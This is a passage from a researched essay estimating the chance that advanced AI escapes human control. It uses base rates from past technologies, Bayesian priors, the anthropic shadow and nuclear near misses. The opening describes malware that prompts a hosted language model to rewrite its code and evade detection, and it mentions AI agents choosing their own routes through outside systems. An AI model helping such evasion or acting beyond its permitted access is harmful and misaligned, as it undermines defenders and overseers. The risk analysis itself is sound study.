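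### Malware that uses language models

Malware that can consult a language model might be able to adapt in some of the ways that worms have not. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used a publicly available model to write the commands it then ran to collect documents. The team linked it to Russian military hackers. The next month the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University.

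In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, a program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that security software wouldn't recognise it. It also had instructions for copying itself to other drives. This is nearly the combination that would worry a defender, but Google judged the program to be an unfinished experiment that couldn't break into anything, and disabled the associated accounts. In February 2026 ESET reported PromptSpy, an Android program that sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and got back instructions for keeping itself open on different models of phone. This is a very narrow form of adaptation to the user's attempts to close it. ESET hadn't yet seen PromptSpy on its customers' devices.

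Malware that relies on a hosted model is also vulnerable because the company running the model can cut off every copy at once, which nobody could do to Conficker. The company can't do this if the malware uses a model that anyone can download, as the New York University prototype did. But such a model takes up many gigabytes and needs a powerful machine, so the old office PCs on which worms survive would have trouble running it.

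So far, AI has probably affected the people who write malware more than the malware itself. In September 2025 a worm spread through hundreds of the shared code packages that programmers build into their own software, and researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought its author had probably used a language model to write part of it. Administrators removed the infected packages, but in November a revised version reached many more. In January 2026 Check Point, another security company, described an elaborate attack kit that a single developer seemed to have produced in about a week, mostly with an AI coding assistant. If malware in past outbreaks adapted only as fast as people could rewrite it, tools that speed up its authors weaken one of the reasons those outbreaks were contained, even if the malware still can't adapt by itself.

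These reports count as early warnings but don't change the scores. None of the programs spread widely while using a model to evade defenders, and none chose its own route through outside systems, as some AI agents did in 2026. But the models they used are already out of date, so the programs' poor performance is weak evidence of what a similar program could do with a current model.

### The scores

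For malware, the operator is whoever released it. Institutions count as having lost control if, for a time, no owner, firm or state could stop the program on the machines it had reached.

| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985 to 1987 | Yes | No, but they took twenty months to stop routine use | Each overdose ended within seconds | Six massive overdoses, three of them fatal |
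| Flash crash, 2010 | No, the selling program followed its instructions | Briefly, over prices | Within 36 minutes of the start of the sale | Large paper losses that mostly reversed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes | The firm did; the exchanges did not | After 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Yes | Yes, over the crashed computers | About 99% within ten days | Billions of dollars |
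| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Within about a week | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Yes, once defenders had blocked its instructions | Yes | Partly; about 500,000 machines still had it in 2019 | Uncertain |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Over where it spread, but not over what it damaged | Yes | Spreading stopped on the authors' end date in 2012 | About a thousand centrifuges, little elsewhere |
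| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Mostly within days; variants were still spreading years later | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Probably, outside Ukraine | Yes | Within days to months, as companies rebuilt their networks | About $10 billion |

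## Turning the record into a probability

The scored tables list many lapses of control, including a few that are still going on, such as the bomb lost off Tybee. If fossil fuels are excluded as a disputed case, the tables contain no example of people permanently losing control of a whole technology. Getting a probability for advanced AI from this record therefore means estimating the rate of an event that the tables never record. Dividing zero by the number of cases gives a rate of zero, but the record is far too short to justify that estimate.

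Engineers face the same problem with software that has passed every test. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the test results with information about the program's inputs and prior assumptions about how likely it is to fail. Any such estimate needs prior assumptions, and an estimate from the control record depends mostly on them.

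### Estimating the rate of an event that has never happened

Suppose each case has the same unknown probability p of ending in failure, independently of the others. Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives a weight to every possible value of p between 0 and 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution makes this weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers the forecaster chooses. Its average is a/(a+b). The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1−p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by this chance, so the new weight is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−1). This is a Beta(a, b+n) distribution, and its average is a/(a+b+n).

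This average is the expected failure rate after n cases without a failure. It is also the probability that the next case will fail, if the next case is like the earlier ones.

The parameters a and b can be understood as the numbers of imaginary failures and successes, respectively, that the forecaster has already seen. Neither has to be a whole number. *Resolving the induction problem* (2020), which takes the idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, compares Beta(1, 1) to a coin whose maker reports that it landed once on heads and once on tails before he sent it.

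With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is initially equally plausible. The expected rate after n clean cases is then 1/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace used it to ask how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has always risen before. The Jeffreys prior sets a = b = 0.5, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 and 1, on the idea that many things happen almost always or almost never. The expected rate is then 1/(2n+2). After ten clean cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, about 8.3%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1/22, about 4.5%.

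The same estimate is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior's average, as *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) sets out. The observed frequency gets the weight n/(n+a+b). With the Jeffreys prior and ten clean cases, the observed frequency of zero gets a weight of 10/11 and the prior's average of 50% gets 1/11. The 4.5% is therefore an eleventh of the 50% that the forecaster assumed at the start.

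### Freitas-Groff's estimate from past inventions

Zach Freitas-Groff's essay *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) applied the Jeffreys prior to the history of technology. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The essay won a second prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story of how they would risk a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. None of them had caused one.

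He estimated the number of these inventions in three ways. First, he grouped them into fairly distinct categories. Second, he counted each invention separately. Third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies attract plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. Running his formula backwards gives the number of cases behind each result.

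| How he counted | Implied number of cases (ten years) | Chance of extinction within ten years of the invention | Chance within fifty years | His "99th percentile" (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories | 10 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.369 |
| Single inventions | About 91 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Estimated from emerging technologies | About 7.5 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.461 |

The figure for distinct categories comes from the calculation above, 1/(2×10+2) = 1/22. The fifty-year chances are slightly higher because they are based on fewer cases (nine categories instead of ten, for example). Presumably some inventions were left out because they are less than fifty years old.

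The last column uses a different formula, 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which gives the failure rate at which a clean record of n cases would occur only 1% of the time. With ten cases, (1−p)^10 = 0.01 gives p = 0.369. If each kind of threatening invention had a 37% chance of wiping out humanity, people would survive ten of them only once in a hundred tries. Freitas-Groff's label suggests that there is a 1% chance that the true rate is higher, but that reading requires a prior, and the formula uses none. Under the Jeffreys prior, there is a 1% chance that the rate exceeds about 0.28. Both numbers are several times the central estimate, so ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

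Four cases leave even more uncertainty. For nuclear, chemical, aviation and computing technologies, the Jeffreys prior gives 1/(2×4+2), or 0.10, and Laplace's rule gives 0.17. The 1% bound is 0.68. These figures are for permanently losing control of a whole technology rather than for human extinction, because nobody has seriously thought that airliners would cause extinction. The 10% estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption of 50%, which the four observations reduce to a fifth of its value.

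### How much the prior decides

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* examines whether 50% is a sensible starting probability, but in a different setting. It forecasts when researchers will build AGI, so the event that hasn't yet happened is a success there and a failure here, though the algebra is the same. The paper treats the 50% chance on the first attempt as the main problem with Laplace's rule, and the Jeffreys prior has the same problem. Applied to inventions, the Jeffreys prior implies that the first threatening invention had an even chance of ending humanity, and that there was an 82% chance that at least one of the first ten would do so. Hardly anyone would have accepted those odds before the record began.

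Davidson's remedy is to choose the starting probability deliberately. If that probability is 1/N, and v is the number of imaginary occurrences of the event (the a of the Beta distribution), the expected rate after n clean cases is 1/(N + n/v). Setting N = 2 and v = 0.5 gives the Jeffreys result again. With N = 100 and the same v, ten clean cases lower the estimate from 1% to 1/120, or 0.83%. The estimate barely changes because, with a 1% risk per case, ten cases in a row would be clean about 90% of the time.

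Jeffreys also proposed a prior for cases where an event may be impossible. Under any Beta prior, the probability that a rate is exactly zero stays at zero, however long the clean record. His alternative, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) describes it, gives an exact law a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over all possible rates. After n cases that fit the law, its probability is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten inventions without the catastrophe would raise the probability of a law that inventions never cause it from 1/2 to 11/12. The chance that the next one causes it is then 1/12 (the probability that the law is false) × 1/12 (the chance of the catastrophe if the law is false), or about 0.7%.

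Giving some probability to a law that rules out failure makes more sense for sunrises than for technologies. A physical law could guarantee the sunrise, but nobody has proposed one that would prevent an invention from escaping control. A forecaster who initially gives such a law only a 10% chance, and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, would put the chance of losing control of the next technology at 3.75% after ten cases without a failure.

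| Prior | After 4 clean cases | After 10 | After 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 17% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 10% | 4.5% | 0.54% |
| Starting probability of 1%, with v = 0.5 | 0.93% | 0.83% | 0.35% |
| Half the weight on an exact law | 2.8% | 0.69% | 0.01% |

After ten clean cases, the highest of these estimates is twelve times the lowest. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his extinction estimates "depend heavily on the prior", because nobody has observed human extinction.

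The choice matters much less for events that have happened several times. There have been five reactor meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years. Simple division gives a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years, and the Jeffreys prior gives 5.5/20,001, or about one per 3,600. A nuclear engineer and a critic of nuclear power could start from quite different priors and still reach similar estimates.

### What counts as a case

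Freitas-Groff's estimate falls from 0.045 to 0.005 when he counts single inventions instead of categories. The history is the same in both counts. Inventions of the same type, such as two kinds of explosive, often share their dangers and the institutions that manage them, so 91 inventions provide much less evidence than 91 independent tests of whether people can survive a dangerous invention. The ten categories are probably closer to independent, though the boundaries between them are a matter of taste.

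Accidents with American nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. None of the 32 on the Pentagon's list caused a nuclear explosion, which gives an estimate of 1/66, or 1.5% per accident. Counting instead the 1,200 or more weapons involved in incidents of any kind up to 1968 gives at most about 0.04% per weapon. Many of the 32 accidents, however, involved bombs without their nuclear capsules. If only eight could have caused a nuclear explosion, the estimate rises to 1/18, or 5.6%. Each estimate is correct for the cases it counts, but a forecaster who applies one to AI has to decide which sort of incident an AI accident would resemble.

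The choice of time unit also affects the probability, and a year isn't a natural unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single case, and Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten separate years and gets 11/21 for the same forecast. They disagree because the first started by assuming an even chance of an earthquake in a decade, while the second assumed an even chance in each year.

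Sevilla and Erdil's replacement gives the same answer however finely one divides the time. If an event has not happened in T years, the probability that it does not happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). No accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion is known in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives a 10/91 chance, about 11%, of at least one in the next ten years. The rule adds one imaginary occurrence to the record, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it overstates the risk when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

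The probability also depends on how many inventions advanced AI counts as. Freitas-Groff's 4.5% is the probability for a single new invention. If advanced AI is ten distinct inventions, each as dangerous as the average past one and independent of the others, the same prior and the same ten past cases without a catastrophe give about a 29% chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

### Extinction, permanent loss and recoverable lapses

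The choice of outcome changes the estimate more than any choice of prior. For an outcome that has occurred s times in n cases, the Jeffreys estimate is (0.5+s)/(1+n). Freitas-Groff uses it to estimate how often inventions that looked as if they could transform the world did so. The formula works equally well for lapses of control. Below, each of the four technologies is one case, and it counts as a lapse if any of its scored events includes one.

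| Outcome | Technologies in which it has happened | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Permanent loss of control over the whole technology | 0 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Loss of some part that nobody has yet regained | 3 of 4: the Tybee bomb, PFAS in the environment, the remaining copies of Conficker | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Institutions lose control of some part and later regain it | 3 of 4: all but aviation | 0.70 | 0.67 |
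| Operators lose control | 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On this count, people should expect a new technology to escape its operators' control at some point, and probably its institutions' control too, at least partly and for a while. Past technologies have mostly stayed under human control only in the sense that people could still direct the technology as a whole, so the record isn't evidence against every kind of AI accident.

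The method is also flawed because it gives extinction and permanent loss of control the same 10% in the table, although extinction is only one way of permanently losing control and so should be less likely than all the ways together. Any outcome that has never occurred gets the same number, however strange it is. Eleven mutually exclusive outcomes that had never occurred would get 10% each, for a total of 110%. An estimate of extinction therefore needs a lower starting probability than an estimate of permanent loss, and the tally of past cases can't provide it.

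Freitas-Groff deals with this partly by using other reference classes, such as natural disasters and the spread of more capable species. Together they give him a probability of between 1/10,000 and 1/6 that AGI causes extinction by 2070. He estimates that AGI might come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources. He expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to lie somewhere between these two ranges, which is a very loose estimate. He told a reader of the essay that AI systems could control a large share of resources while people still decided what the systems did with them.

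Counting events instead of technologies would overstate how often control lapses. Institutions lost control, at least briefly or in part, in 14 of the 22 scored events, but those events are in the tables because control was in doubt. The only two flights in the tables both crashed, while airlines recently had about one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. The events may be slightly better evidence of what follows a lapse. In two of the 14, the Tybee bomb and PFAS, the entry for recovery is still "not yet", which gives 2.5/15, or 17%, for the chance that a lapse lasts. People have only partly regained control of Conficker and CFCs, and counting those as lasting losses too raises the figure to 4.5/15, or 30%. Both figures are probably too high, since people remember long-lasting failures better than quickly fixed ones.

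Product recalls offer larger samples. Freitas-Groff estimates that manufacturers recall about 58% of car models within fifty years of production, and about 8% for a defect that could kill. About a third of the new drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010 had a safety problem that came to light after approval, but companies withdrew only 1.35% for safety reasons. Serious defects are common, and institutions can usually correct them without giving up the product.

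Fossil fuels show how much one disputed classification matters in such a small class. If governments' ability to shut them down counts as control, they are a fifth case without a lasting loss of control, and the estimated probability of such a loss falls from 10% to 8%. If it doesn't, they are a loss that people haven't yet reversed, and the estimate rises to 1.5/6, or 25%.

### Whether the figure is too high or too low

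Freitas-Groff thinks his estimate of extinction risk, based on past inventions, should perhaps be treated as an upper bound, because it starts from a 50% prior and leaves out other information, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The 50% prior is a good reason to treat the estimate this way. Humanity's long survival is a weaker reason, because for nearly all of that time people had no invention that could have killed everyone, so their survival is mainly evidence about natural dangers.

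Other considerations push the estimate up. A list of inventions that someone could imagine ending the world will include many that never came close, and each of these adds as much to n as the hydrogen bomb does. If only three of the ten categories had been real tests, the estimate would be 1/8, or 12.5%. The count also leaves out near misses, and it would make any technology look safer than it is, because nobody could have survived extinction to record it. Freitas-Groff treats the recall rates for potentially fatal defects as an upper bound on the chance of a defect that could cause extinction. But he thinks his estimates of how often a defect actually kills a product's owner may be too low as a guide to AI, because ordinary products are less threatening than advanced AI and easier to monitor. He also expects estimates from natural and accidental dangers to be too low, because a system that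 pursues goals could be much better at killing everyone than an accident is.

The upper bound therefore holds only for inventions of the kind he counted. It applies to AI only to the extent that AI resembles them, and the formula assumes that resemblance. When he published *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* on a forum, one reader worried that it could create "a false sense of security". Freitas-Groff told another reader that the exercise had lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction, but that his final estimates were still higher than the priors in the essay.

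## Checking the record for luck, effort and survivorship

The estimates from past inventions rely on a clean record without adjusting for reasons it may look better than it should. People may have been lucky. They may also have worked so hard to control these technologies that the record is a poor guide to one they handle with less effort. The record also could not include human extinction, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

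### The anthropic shadow

Suppose that each of 1,000 inhabited planets has an even chance of a colossal volcanic eruption in a given million years, and that such an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape an eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 still have inhabitants afterwards. Historians on these 550 planets would find that only one in eleven of them had had an eruption. If they took that as the risk, they would put it at 9% when it is 50%.

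*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses these probabilities to argue that people underestimate dangers that could have wiped them out. Let P be the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that people survive it. Survivors find the catastrophe in their past with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ). P is larger than this by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which is 5.5 here and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history of the chance of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

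Most of the examples Ćirković and colleagues give are natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they also discuss particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions for billions of years and the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends the reasoning to earlier predictions of doom that didn't come true. If the argument is right, the fact that none of ten threatening inventions caused extinction is worth almost nothing as evidence.

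### Why survival is evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The example fixes the risk at 50%, but people on Earth are trying to find out their risk. The difference shows if we add 1,000 calmer planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10%, and consider a woman who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on. Her planet's history contains no eruption.

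| | 1,000 dangerous planets | 1,000 calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption | 50% | 10% |
| Planets still inhabited afterwards | 550 | 910 |
| Inhabited planets with no eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Share of inhabited planets with a clean record | 91% | 99% |

Nearly all the inhabited planets of both kinds have a clean record, so a clean record hardly helps her work out which kind she is on. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But many more of the calm planets are still inhabited, so her survival is also evidence that she is on a calm one. Together, her survival and the clean record give odds of 900 to 500 in favour of a calm planet. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone or if they always killed everyone. Thomas regards the shadow argument as a form of base-rate neglect, because it leaves out the evidence about risk that survival already provides.

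He compares this to a man who measures a coin's bias by flipping it many times while his dog might bark at some of the heads. If the dog never barks, the man learns nothing more about the coin, because he has already counted the heads. Similarly, a Martian watching the Earth from a safe distance could have seen everyone there die, but she has the same evidence about eruptions as the people on Earth, so they should reach the same estimate.

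A 2022 post by tobycrisford, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is evidence about risk. In its example, a player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and survives a round of Russian roulette. Across all games, players who plan to keep the same gun survive two rounds about half the time, while players who plan to switch do so about once in 1,000 games. A survivor should therefore keep the gun, whereas the choice wouldn't matter if survival were no evidence about which gun it was. A commenter who had defended the opposite view later withdrew it.

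The shadow argument works if there are a great many inhabited planets and a person should reason as if she were a random pick from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. The post finds no good reason for such a narrow comparison group. Thomas acknowledges that his own analysis depends on how someone should reason about chances before knowing who or where they are, which is disputed. Turchin defends a weaker version, in which the shadow shortens the Earth's expected habitable future only modestly but makes it more likely that some catastrophe is overdue and that small human actions could trigger it. The two-gun case makes Thomas's position easier to accept than either version of the shadow. If Thomas is right, Freitas-Groff's 4.5% doesn't need to be raised to allow for survivorship.

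### Losses of control that leave witnesses

The shadow argument, even if accepted, doesn't apply to most of the scored events. People were still there to record the lost bomb at Tybee and the spread of Conficker, so Q and the correction factor are both 1. The same is true of permanently losing control of a technology without dying out, since the survivors would be living with the result. The bias could therefore affect a count of extinctions but not a count of lesser losses.

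*Nuclear Fine Tuning* argues that selection also hides catastrophes that would leave a much smaller population, because fewer people would be alive afterwards to look back on them. If P is still 50%, the correction factor is 1.5 for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and 1.06 for one that kills a tenth. So selection is a weak explanation for why no human-made disaster has killed a tenth of the world's people, when the Second World War killed 2% or 3%.

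Missing documents are a more ordinary problem, and probably a larger one. The United States eventually declassifies many of its files, while most other nuclear states release far less. The cases on lists of nuclear close calls are therefore mostly American, and the true number must be higher.

### Near misses and the yearly risk

A near miss is an event that almost led to a catastrophe. The simplest estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war ignores near misses and uses only the time that has passed without such a war. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no accidental nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule then gives about a 1.3% chance of one in the coming year.

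A forecaster can estimate the yearly risk of war by multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that each ends in war. Suppose she starts by putting that chance at 1 in 10, about as firmly as if she had seen one war in ten cases. After n harmless near misses in 77 years, she would put the chance for the next one at 1/(10 + n), and the yearly risk at n/77 × 1/(10 + n).

| Near misses since 1949 | Chance that the next one leads to war | Yearly risk |
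|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.65% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.87% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

If historians found ten more cases in the archives, doubling the count to 20, the estimated risk would rise by only a third. Each new case raises the estimated frequency of near misses but lowers the estimated chance that one ends in war. No matter how many cases they found, the estimated risk would stay below 1/77, or 1.3%.

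The count depends heavily on the definition, but the estimate isn't very sensitive to the count. Lists of the serious cases usually include about a dozen, while *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. Its examples include an American warning in October 1960 that put the certainty of an attack at 99.9% after a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon.

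How close each case came to war matters more. If each of ten near misses had had a 50% chance of causing a war, the world would have avoided war in all ten only about once in a thousand tries, so a chance that high is hard to believe. With a 10% chance each, it would avoid war about 35% of the time, and with 1%, about 90%. The clean record is therefore less than three times as likely at 1% as at 10%, although the two imply yearly risks of 0.13% and 1.3%. For comparison, Rethink Priorities used historical evidence and the views of experts and forecasters to estimate a yearly risk of about 1.1% for any nuclear war, including a deliberate one, and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia.

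Reactors allow a more direct method because analysts can compare the costs of their many small accidents with those of the large ones. According to *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015), Wheatley and colleagues used a large database of nuclear incidents to estimate an even chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 12 years, Chernobyl within 27 and Fukushima within 50. Analysts have no similar scale that connects false alarms to nuclear war.

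### Recklessness or working safeguards

Buck (2020), in *How good is humanity at coordination?*, describes two camps of people who work on catastrophic risks and draw opposite conclusions from the same history of near misses. One camp regards the near misses as proof that people can't be trusted with very dangerous technology, and tends to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40% to 80%. The other emphasises that no nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945, and tends to put the risk at 1% to 10%. Buck, who belongs to the first camp, admits that he would have lost a bet in 1945 on how many nuclear weapons countries would use, but thinks he would have won bets on how recklessly they would behave.

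In the comments on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Rohin Shah defends the optimists. He thinks the lack of really bad failures implies that some "filter" makes them unlikely, even though nobody knows what it is. *Less Hollywood More Car Crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, offers some support. It says that most of the steps towards nuclear war have happened at some point, but the chance of each leading to something worse is low because people usually stay calm. It adds that there have been so many near misses that even a low chance is worrying.

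Some nuclear near misses are better evidence of working safeguards than others, which owe more to luck. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, at least one independent safeguard, the ground radar, was working. At Goldsboro, a single unreliable switch prevented a nuclear detonation. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that without Arkhipov and Petrov there might already have been a global nuclear war. That probably overstates Petrov's part, but Arkhipov was on B-59 only by chance, and a safeguard that depends on who happens to be aboard is mostly luck. A near miss is good evidence for safeguards only when several independent ones were still in place.

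A filter is also hard to apply to AI if nobody can identify it. Developers could build something similar if the filter consists of radar checks and two-person rules, but leaders' fear of retaliation may have no equivalent in an AI accident.

### Benign draws from the urn

Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the shadow argument, has also suggested that humanity has been lucky in what it has invented. In 2019 he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it, for example by killing at least 15% of the world's people. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes mainly to luck rather than care or wisdom.

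Bostrom's best example is the nuclear bomb, which needs uranium or plutonium that takes a large industrial effort to produce. If passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass could cause a nuclear explosion, any small group could destroy a city. Nobody arranged for bombs to be hard to make. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce something about as dangerous as the easy bomb, which will very probably devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at preventive policing and global cooperation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Economist Robin Hanson worries that stronger global government could itself become a single point of failure.

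The urn doesn't change the forecast as much as it seems to. If technologies come out at random, a harmless one is as good a reason to expect the next to do no harm as a dangerous one that people managed well, so the estimate from ten inventions stays the same. But anyone who argues that existing institutions could control a dangerous AI needs examples of them controlling something dangerous, and harmless technologies don't provide any. Nuclear weapons are the best example in the record, and even their control has depended partly on how hard the material is to make. The random draw is also a questionable assumption for AI, since developers can study what they are building before they release it.

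### What precautions contributed

People took some precautions before a technology's first use. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), an analysis by Konopinski and colleagues fairly definitively ruled this out. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, reportedly considered three in a million to be about the highest acceptable risk. Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure.

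Far more precautions followed, including coded locks, inspectors and air safety rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every country has agreed to do without nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections. Only a handful of countries have built them since.

The record therefore shows how often technologies fail when people take precautions, but little about how often they would fail without them. The gap can be large. The fatal accident rate for commercial jets is now a tiny fraction of the 1959 rate, after decades of better engineering and regulation. Applying the recent rate to a new technology would assume it had benefited from similar experience, but AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years.

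This weakens the argument that AI needs no drastic measures because past technologies stayed under control without them. The natural reply is that ordinary institutions supplied most of the precautions, without a halt to research or a world government. Narayanan and Kapoor never proposed doing without regulation. Flying became safer mostly because accident investigators, regulators and manufacturers learned from one crash after another, and exchanges added trading pauses within weeks of the flash crash.

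The reply is convincing for aviation, computing and most of the chemical industry, but not for weapons. Governments don't let private citizens own nuclear bombs, and nearly all of them have given up chemical weapons under inspection. These measures would seem drastic for a commercial product, but they may not deserve much credit for the good outcome. *Notes on Atomic Obsession*, a summary of a sceptical book about nuclear fears, reports that cooperative security treaties may have contributed little to nuclear security and may even have made it worse. If so, the outcome owes more to leaders' caution, the difficulty of making bombs, or luck, none of which is a policy that AI developers could copy.

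Ordinary institutions also need time and survivable accidents to learn from. They were slow to withdraw the Therac-25 and to finish fitting locks to American nuclear weapons based in allied countries. People can die during such delays, but institutions could still correct these mistakes afterwards. The record therefore reasonably supports ordinary regulation of AI systems whose failures are limited and visible, like those of aircraft and most software. For systems that could do as much damage as nuclear weapons, the closest precedent involves locks, inspectors and bans, so confidence based on that precedent is not a reason to do without such measures.

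## Judging claims that a new technology is an exception

The record of past technologies supports a forecast about AI only if AI is similar enough to them. People who reject the forecast usually argue that AI is an exception. The usual reply, that somebody has said this about most new technologies, is true, but some of those people were right.

### Whether "technology" is a useful category

One objection is that AI can't be an exception to the rule about technology because there is no such rule. The word "technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have little in common beyond applying knowledge. The objection applies equally to claims that technology is generally harmful and claims that it is generally good. Optimists also tend to leave nuclear and chemical weapons out of their list of successes, even though weapons are technologies too. Someone who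 thought of AI as a weapon or an alien mind would start from quite different precedents.

Defenders reply that a rule can be useful even if it has exceptions. Most people think lying is wrong and want a strong reason before they excuse a lie, even though they don't think all lies are alike. "Technology usually turns out well" could work the same way, as a presumption that enough evidence can override. Defenders add that the presumption corrects a bias, because many people distrust new inventions while happily using those of the previous decade. The presumption doesn't have to make anyone complacent, since someone can expect AI to be the best technology ever and still think a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high.

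Adding cases to a reference class reduces the error that comes from having few cases, but not the error from having the wrong ones. For example, data on a million ploughs would not help a forecaster predict how a computer worm spreads. So a bolder defence is mistaken when it claims that forecasters have to use the broadest class available because nobody has yet built advanced AI and more cases make an estimate more accurate.

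The presumption is also about whether technologies do good, which is a separate question from control, since people can control a technology that does great harm. In a forecast about control, both sides have a burden of proof. Someone who relies on the record of past technologies has to show that AI shares the features that kept them under control, and someone who calls AI an exception has to show that it lacks one of those features and that the lack matters.

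### When the outside view works

There is good evidence that people are too quick to treat a case as an exception. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members estimated that a draft would take eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this, but his estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The curriculum took eight more years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

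In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast "surely a fluke" and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. Larger samples are better evidence. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) found that rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, and that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He also describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, asked first about their own and their peers' entrance scores, rated themselves about 20% lower.

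Flyvbjerg says the outside view needs reliable data as well as a well-chosen reference class. He accepts that it may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky had already called some problems "essentially unique" because they have hardly any useful past data. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia.

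They suggested that forecasters could sometimes get round this by predicting a different quantity. The percentages by which two unrelated inventions exceed their budgets may be comparable even if their costs are not. An article in McKinsey Quarterly applies similar reasoning to the CT scanner, which the British company EMI developed in the 1970s. Although the scanner was new, other companies had entered unfamiliar markets before. EMI had little experience of selling medical equipment and tried to do everything itself. Competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and it eventually left the market.

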